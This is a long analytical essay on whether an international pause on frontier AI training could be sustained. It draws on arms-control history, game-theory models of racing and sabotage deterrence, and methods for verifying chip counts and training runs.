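The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and used satellites to check compliance. They added inspections on the ground in 1987 with the INF Treaty, which banned a class of medium-range missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors measured radiation from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Despite good detection, the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has still fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

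The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says Russia then stopped meeting its verification obligations but promised to respect the main limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States had not replied when New START expired on 5 February 2026.

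As of December 2026, no binding limit on the US or Russian nuclear arsenal is in force, and nobody is negotiating one. The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to accept a cap, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each (AP's *China and Russia say they and US agree on UN reforms*). The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results.

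New START's limits formally stayed in force for more than five years after inspections stopped. Both sides probably tolerated this because each already had more than enough warheads to destroy the other and would have gained little from a few hundred more. AI developers don't expect to reach a point where a better model is worth so little. The treaty's end also shows how an agreement between two powers can break down when a third becomes strong enough to matter.

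### Germ weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to destroy their stocks and, since 1987, to report each year on their laboratories.

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The programme made huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of the agents for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to inspect the site. They learned how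 large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that cheats could still hide their work at undeclared sites and worrying that its companies' secrets would be exposed.

The United States could risk signing a biological weapons ban that it had no way of checking, because it had already renounced such weapons in 1969 and its nuclear weapons deterred biological attacks. A government that stopped training AI models could take the same risk only if it were confident that a rival's secret model would not overcome its other defences.

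The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is much stricter. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy them while inspectors watch. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of it had been destroyed, eleven years after the final deadline. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

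Inspectors have had more success with declared stocks than with hidden ones. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member country at 12 hours' notice, and that country can't refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no member has ever used this power. Governments may fear the embarrassment of accusing a country and finding nothing. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia's veto blocked tougher action in the Security Council.

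Poison gas was easier to give up than most weapons, because soldiers can wear masks, the wind can change, and the great powers had more effective ways to kill. Yet earlier promises not to use it collapsed during the First World War. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that states generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, with each side complying because the other does. Such restraint can break down quickly once either side cheats.

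### The ozone layer

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The main cause was CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987. At first it required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The members soon agreed to phase them out completely. They gave poorer countries about ten extra years and set up a fund, since worth more than $4 billion, to help those countries pay for the change. They also banned trade in the gases with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances it covers.

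Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, and scientists check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. The monitoring worked, but took about six years to detect thousands of tonnes of illegal gas.

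The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements, but it had unusual advantages. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the benefits to the country of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs even if no other country did the same, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. No country expected giving up CFCs to make it lose a war, but a country that paused AI alone could not rule that out.

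### What the lasting agreements had in common

The agreements that held differ most clearly from the ones that failed in how easily a breach could be detected. Any country with the right instruments could detect an atmospheric nuclear test, and no navy could conceal a new battleship for long, but Biopreparat stayed hidden for sixteen years. Vaynman and Volpe looked for a similar pattern across 24 military technologies, comparing how easily outsiders could tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and businesses used the technology. When the two versions were hard to tell apart and the technology was in use almost everywhere, as with cyber weapons and small drones, states almost never managed to limit it. Inspections close enough to detect cheating would also have revealed too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place AI in it.

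Having few parties also helps. Three governments were enough to make the test ban worthwhile, and five were enough to settle the size of the world's main battle fleets. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake, and thinks a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both features. But New START also had only two parties, and China's growing arsenal became one of the main obstacles to replacing it.

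Most of the successful bargains let the parties keep what they valued most. Navies scrapped dozens of old or unfinished ships but kept their best ones, and the five original nuclear powers kept their bombs. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons did require countries to destroy their stocks, but the strongest members could still rely on nuclear weapons. An AI pause would do well by this standard, because companies could go on selling their existing models. But it would also preserve the parties' ranking at the time it began. Japan accepted third place in naval strength in 1922 but was no longer willing to by 1934, so a government might sign a pause that its successors would refuse to renew.

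Substitutes make it easier for countries to accept limits, but can defeat the limits' purpose. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced CFCs with chemicals that did much less damage to the ozone layer. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited atmospheric nuclear tests, but the arms race continued with underground ones. An AI pause would resemble the test ban more than the Montreal Protocol if developers replaced bigger training runs with better training methods, because AI would keep advancing.

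Fear brought about several of these agreements, especially after the Cuban missile crisis and the discovery of the ozone hole. Many writers in Hatz's review doubt that AI could have the same effect, because governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Yet the Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima. Shared alarm seems to help only when governments fear the technology more than they fear each other, which was not the case in 1946.

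### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of the comparison say that arms control never stopped research, as a pause would have to. The NUS commentary argues that it succeeded by managing the deployment of weapons, through inspections and a balance of power, while research in physics continued. It adds that these arrangements took decades to build and still have large gaps. The commentary quotes Anthropic's admission that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

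Arms control sometimes limited development as well as deployment. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972–2002) forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop or test several kinds of missile defence, including systems based at sea or in space. Nuclear test bans also interfered with development, since engineers learned from each explosion whether a design worked. A frontier training run is similar in some respects, because it is a large, expensive experiment and nobody knows exactly what the resulting model can do until the run is done. The critics are right, however, that ordinary laboratory research stayed legal.

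Some agreements take decades, but others take far less time. Governments negotiated over chemical weapons for most of the 1980s, and the convention came into force only in 1997. The Washington conference, however, lasted less than three months. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban in under two weeks in Moscow, after years of fruitless talks about a complete ban, and the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole by little more than two years. None of these three agreements depended on foreign inspectors. An AI agreement might be reached as quickly if it covered only what governments can already see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Rules about what happens inside them would probably take much longer.

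The hardest objection concerns what inspectors can measure. The Australian Institute of International Affairs accepts nuclear arms control as a model for AI rules, with declared thresholds and crisis channels, but not as a way to enforce them. It argues that inspectors can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium but can't examine an AI model in the same way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. There is not yet a comparable way to detect a model's harmful behaviour in advance.

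Baker replies that inspectors could count the chips instead. Countries have already disclosed more sensitive information than the location of a data centre. Nearly all of them have declared their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the owners' data. That work was unfinished when Baker wrote in 2023. Even the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting early with a limited system for AI and expanding it when governments are ready.

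Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden uranium because they aren't radioactive, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights but not a bomb. Both points come from one of the works Hatz reviews, which still favours controlling chips.

Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone is less of an obstacle to a pause than it first appears, because it mainly concerns separating military AI from civilian AI, which a general limit on training would not require. The Partial Test Ban avoided the same difficulty by forbidding every nuclear explosion above ground, even for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. But a pause that allowed people to keep using existing models would create a similar problem, because inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted inference on the same chips. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a battleship under construction but as easy to convert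 to another use as an aircraft factory, and governments between the wars managed to limit battleships but not aircraft. The safest rule to enforce would therefore limit the number of chips in one place, whatever their use, though it would also sacrifice the most services.

Supporters of a pause also reply that it doesn't have to work perfectly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea, but a world with nine nuclear powers is very probably safer than one with 25. This comparison makes an imperfect AI pause look better than it is, because a tenth nuclear power adds to an existing danger, while a single secret AI project might defeat the whole purpose of a pause. Delay is a better measure of partial success. Suppose rivals racing openly would reach a dangerous model in six months, while a country cheating in secret with fewer chips would need two years. A pause that failed completely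 after two years would still have gained eighteen months. But by then the country that kept its word would be in a bad position, unless it had discovered the cheating early enough to respond.

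## Would rival states keep to a pause?

A government that agrees to a pause must keep deciding whether to honor it, and its best choice depends partly on what the other side does. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, can show when rivals have reason to keep their word, but its answers are only as reliable as the guesses behind them.

Suppose the United States and China can each pause or race, and each government scores the outcomes. Racing while the other side pauses brings a lead and scores 5. A joint pause scores 3, a joint race scores 1, and pausing while the other side races scores 0. In each cell of the table, the American score comes first.

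| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if China pauses and 1 rather than 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other.

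Now suppose both governments believe that if either country races, there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of the resulting AI. They score this disaster as a loss of 30 points for each country, no matter who caused it. The expected loss is 3 points, so both scores fall by 3 in every cell where at least one country races.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
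| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China races, the United States should still race, because −2 is better than −3. But if China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too, which scores 3, than by racing, which scores 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, because neither government could do better by changing course on its own.

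### What decides which game it is

The two tables differ only in the governments' beliefs about the danger. Racing alone gains a government 2 points over a joint pause, so the game becomes a stag hunt once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds 2 points. For a 30-point disaster, the threshold is a probability of just under 7%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. It scores a joint pause as 0, a safe victory as *W* and a disaster as a loss of *D*. Racing alone is then better than a joint pause only if the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But presidents, not chief executives, would make this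 decision, and a president might score victory much higher. One commenter notes that superintelligence could let people live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for AI that can take over most or all economically and militarily important thinking from people. In their model, each country chooses between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose first place is worth 10 points more than second, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Speeding up then raises its expected score by 3 points, before subtracting for the shared danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers its expected score by less than 3 points, and a stag hunt if it lowers it by more. Both countries keep building in this model,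 so it describes pacing better than a pause.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it would bring, is also a reason not to race. Rivals might go to war to prevent that advantage, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. They therefore regard the race as a problem of trust between rivals.

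Even in a stag hunt, a pause demands a lot of trust, because each government has to expect the other to pause. With the scores in the second table, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to do so. If the chance of disaster were 20% instead of 10%, that threshold would fall to 20%. A greater fear of defeat would raise the threshold, to 89% if pausing alone scored −10 instead of −3. Such fear may lead governments that understand the danger to race anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

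### Why a government might not cheat

A pause can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides face the same choice again and again. Treat the scores in the first table as points per period, and suppose each side pauses until it discovers a breach, then races for good. A government that keeps the pause gets 3 every period. A government that cheats gets 5 every period until the other side finds out, *L* periods later, and 1 every period after that. Let *d* be the weight a government gives the next period compared with the present one. Keeping the pause pays when

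3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *d*ᴸ, or *d*ᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In the fraction, 5 − 3 is what a cheat gains each period before discovery, and 5 − 1 is how far its score falls afterwards. *d* must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, about 0.84 if it takes four, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. A less patient state can therefore still have reason to keep to a pause if cheating would be detected sooner.

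The weight a government gives the next period must also reflect the chance that the agreement will collapse for an unrelated reason. If the government puts this chance at 10% per period, the weight can be at most 0.9. It would then be tempted to cheat unless the other side could detect a breach within six periods.

In an article in Mint, the economist Barry Eichengreen joins Fithian and Holliday in arguing that a pause could last a decade or more, because leaders should understand that they are in a repeated game, that others will be monitoring them, and that the losses from a broken agreement may far exceed any immediate gain. The argument is sound if its conditions hold, but the three acknowledge that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience and that the pause might not last without a thorough count of existing chips.

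A fixed end date would also make a pause harder to sustain. In the final period, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. A pause that the parties can renew avoids the problem, since nobody knows which period will be the last. The problem also disappears in a stag hunt, where neither side gains by cheating if the other cooperates, even on the final day.

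### If a cheat could win before anyone noticed

The threat to race after discovering a breach is worthless if the other state has already won by then, because the loser can no longer retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who think this problem makes a treaty hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of a few months could become permanent, making the temptation to break the treaty too great. Hunter Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas on the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it.

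In the repeated game, let *w* be the chance that a government that cheats wins before it is discovered and scores 5 in every later period. A government then does at least as well by keeping the pause only when *d*ᴸ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.5. If *w* is 25% and detection takes four periods, *d* has to be at least about 0.90 instead of 0.84. If *w* is above 50%, no amount of patience is enough. A score of 5 is also modest for permanent victory. If victory were worth 20 points per period, the pause would fail once *w* passed about 10.5%, even if governments were perfectly patient and every cheat that had not yet won were punished immediately.

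*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast a race to superintelligence with nuclear conflict. If a nuclear first strike has a 10% chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and the cost of the attack itself is ignored, striking makes sense only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation. In a race to superintelligence, the loser cannot strike back, and it suffers fully if the winner loses control of the technology. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a state from losing the race or from the harm it would suffer if the winner lost control.

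A belief that racing is dangerous still helps sustain a pause, because a government won't want to start a secret project that it thinks would probably end badly. But the government may not know that its rival thinks the same, and a rival that could win in secret is harder to trust.

If a country doubts the danger, its willingness to keep to a pause depends on whether others would discover its cheating before it won the race. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think they would, because the country would have to disguise what a huge number of chips were doing for months or years. Better training methods would make cheating easier to hide, so an agreement that was stable in its second year might become unstable by its eighth, even if no country's intentions had changed.

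Abraham and colleagues also examine a game that ends when someone builds the decisive system. Suppose a country that sped up alone could expect to be 10 points better off when the system arrives, even after allowing for the danger, but would do 1 point worse in every period until then. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance of the system arriving in a given period is below about 9%. The assumption that speeding up costs money in the meantime is questionable, since AI companies can sell each improved model. On the other hand, the chance of arrival in the game is the same whatever the countries do, whereas a pause that worked would lower that chance and so become easier to continue.

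### Models of the race

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, and the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe. If skill and caution both range from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and an 80% chance for five such teams. With two teams, the chance falls to zero if they consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster.

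When two hostile teams in the model know each other's skill as well as their own, the danger rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners. Monitoring a pause would not necessarily have the same effect, since inspectors would need to learn whether a country was training a forbidden model, not how good its researchers were. The teams in the model also cannot choose to stop, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move them away from the dangerous result.

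Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do allow the players to stop. Two states choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If a state that paused wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. The result also depends on which state is ahead, how much better winning is than losing, and how uncertain the technology is. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

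| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. A moratorium therefore serves each state's own interest if catastrophe is bad enough compared with victory, and trust matters less as *C* rises. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser would help, and so does doubt about whether anyone can win the sprint.

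A pause is harder to sustain when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, but the follower should race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. By this reasoning, a large American lead could make it harder to hold China to a pause.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, because experts, voters and governments have become more worried since 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Concern has spread, but we can't infer from that what value of *C* any government would use. Political concern can also recede. One of their examples is President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The model also favors a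 pause by assuming that it removes all the danger from the AI that somebody eventually builds. A pause that cut the risk from 15% to 10% would be worth much less.

### Threatening to sabotage a cheat

A country that discovers a breach could attack the project as well as start racing again. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because its own survival would be at risk whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

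The attacks could begin with spying and covert sabotage of a training run. If that failed, a government could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter fully automated AI research. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

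*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI, assesses deterrence by sabotage against seven conditions for success and finds most of them doubtful. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth an attack. Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the attacker may itself be deterred, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), object that a country loses about as much by stopping voluntarily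 as by having its project wrecked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of the differences from nuclear deterrence don't matter because sabotage is meant to prevent a rival's victory rather than retaliate for it. They expect automated research to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They accept that sabotage could start a war, but argue that an unrestrained race could too.

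In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that both paths risk escalation. They also suggest that deterrence would gain time but probably not last, because better chips and methods would make projects harder to stop.

Sabotage looks more useful as support for a pause than as a replacement for one. MIRI wants red lines much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in large numbers in data centres, because other countries could see a breach at those stages. A treaty could define those lines, and the threat of sabotage would then reduce the chance that a cheating state wins before anyone can respond. Suppose a secret project had a 60% chance of permanent victory worth 5 points per period, which is too high for any pause to survive. If sabotage would defeat half of the projects that would otherwise win, the chance falls to 30%, and with detection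 after one period the pause holds if *d* is at least 0.71. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to verified agreements. But an attack based on bad intelligence would be far more dangerous than a mistaken decision to resume training.

Some RAND researchers prefer strategies that don't depend on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to withstand whatever a rival builds, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. If a rival's victory would do less damage, a government could pause even if it were less sure that the rival was pausing too.

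### What the models leave out

These models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, and that the governing party may prefer whatever helps it win. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care little about what happens later, although the rewards of a long secret project might also go to a successor. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a settlement made under Chinese threats as weakness, even if it served American interests. A company might also break the pause without its government's knowledge, so a breach would not always show what the government intended.

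Most of the models have only two players, a reasonable simplification while the United States and China dominate frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a moratorium would be feasible under fewer conditions. More players also make a breach harder to punish, because if every country responds to one cheat by racing, those that kept their word suffer too. A country without a serious AI programme may still be able to start a war, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer war to domination by whoever wins the AI race.

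The most serious omission may be mistaken or conflicting beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose the United States puts the chance of disaster at 10% and China puts it at 3%. With the scores used earlier, China expects 4.1 points from racing alone and 3 from a joint pause, so it races. The United States foresees this and races too, although it would have kept to a joint pause, so persuading only the more worried government achieves little.

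Governments can also be wrong about whether the other side has cheated. If each period has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement, the agreement has a 36% chance of surviving twenty periods. The parties could respond more gently, for example by demanding an explanation and suspending the pause for one period before returning to it. The agreement could then survive a false alarm, but governments would have less to fear from being caught cheating.

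## Could cheating on a pause be detected and stopped?

A government that secretly trained a forbidden model would need AI chips, electricity, engineers and time, and its rivals could look for signs of all four. The effort required would depend on the project's size. Fithian told Nautilus that any discussion of verification has to start with what scale of cheating would matter.

### How many chips a cheat would need

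Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or roughly 100,000 chips a month.

| Training run (operations) | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in a month | Chips needed to finish in a year |
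|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 290 | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 145 million | 4.8 million | 400,000 |

The run in the last row is about ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Fithian estimates that Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At this rate, that is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and probably more because Astra's chips were newer.

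Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that a country could hardly hide a training run well beyond Astra's scale, and the arithmetic supports them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 400,000 H100s would cost over $12 billion, and they would use as much electricity as nearly half a million American homes.

A pause might forbid much smaller runs, though, and a cheat who trains more slowly needs fewer chips. Inspectors would probably notice 400,000 chips running for a year, but it's hard to see how they could be sure of finding 80. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces the 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU*, raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, a training run size below which nobody can enforce the rule.

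### Who could cut off the supply

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip with specialised software and pays another company to make it. The factory starts with a disc of very pure silicon, prints the circuit onto it with light, layer by layer, and treats each layer with chemicals. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), drawing on OECD figures, reports that production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals.

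A few companies dominate the hardest steps in making AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and only Samsung and Intel come close to matching its factories. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because later production would stop without it.

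Fithian concludes that a few governments could cut off the supply of new chips. Chip factories are also easier to monitor than data centres because, according to *We need a hardware moratorium now*, data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not.

Export controls have tested how well chokepoints work. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still buys other components abroad. Chinese factories have made usable AI chips with older equipment, so the controls have slowed China but not stopped it. Over ten years, China could also develop the missing machines, unless it had agreed not to.

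The chokepoints also favor the United States. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that most of the companies that control them are in countries traditionally allied with the United States. These countries could cut off a cheater in China, but China could not use the chokepoints against one in the United States. Its nearest equivalent is rare earths, since it refines most of the world's supply. A pause that relied on chokepoints would therefore have to let Chinese inspectors count the chips leaving factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Taiwan would find this hard to accept because China claims it as its own territory.

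### Finding the chips already sold

Controlling new chips does nothing about the ones already in use, so a pause would have to begin by counting those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how owners could declare their chips and foreign inspectors could then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because advances in training may let many smaller sites work together as one.

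Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send a coded reply to servers in known places, and the servers would time it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Inspectors would then need to visit owners less often. But a dishonest owner might extract the secret key that identifies the chip, so chip makers would probably have to make their chips more secure first.

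Fithian expects the paper records to be good. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. That is a good reason to expect an honest count from companies, but a government that buys chips for a secret project has no deduction to claim. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* describes how little companies reveal about the hardware they use, and mentions reports that Chinese companies have illicitly acquired export-controlled chips. A company that registered such chips would be admitting to smuggling, so the census might have to start with an amnesty.

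Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and a census finds 99% of them. The other 200,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks if one government held them all. Thousands of owners would probably hold most of the missing chips, but a government that hid only 8,000 could do the same run in a year. Those 8,000 chips are 0.04% of the total, and no realistic census is that accurate. A census can rule out a project much larger than Astra, but smaller ones have to be detected some other way.

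### Telling training from inference

With companies still running existing models, inspectors would have to establish that none of the work in a busy data centre was forbidden training.

To verify a pause, inspectors would mainly have to check the size of training runs. They would not have to measure how capable a model was, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks nobody can do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes other claims that governments might want to check, such as those about safety tests and evaluation results, but a pause depends less on these.

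Inspectors could check that by accounting for the time of every chip. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days of computing time over 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 99% of that time, 30,000 chip-days remain unexplained. That is just enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but about 1% of what a run of 10²⁶ needs. With a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors could leave a tenth of the chips' time unexplained for more than nine months before it added up to a possible breach. A lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models but takes far more inspection to enforce.

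Inspectors could confirm what a chip was doing by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the work, and none exists. A simpler method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could serve customers efficiently but would be nearly useless for a large joint training run, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement without reading any code.

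Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work. It would also control which other chips the AI chip could connect to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates in November 2024 of how ready such methods were:

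| Method | Readiness in November 2024 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Ready at once | Inspectors need to enter data centres |
| Location reports from chips | Probably needed more secure chips | An owner might extract the secret key |
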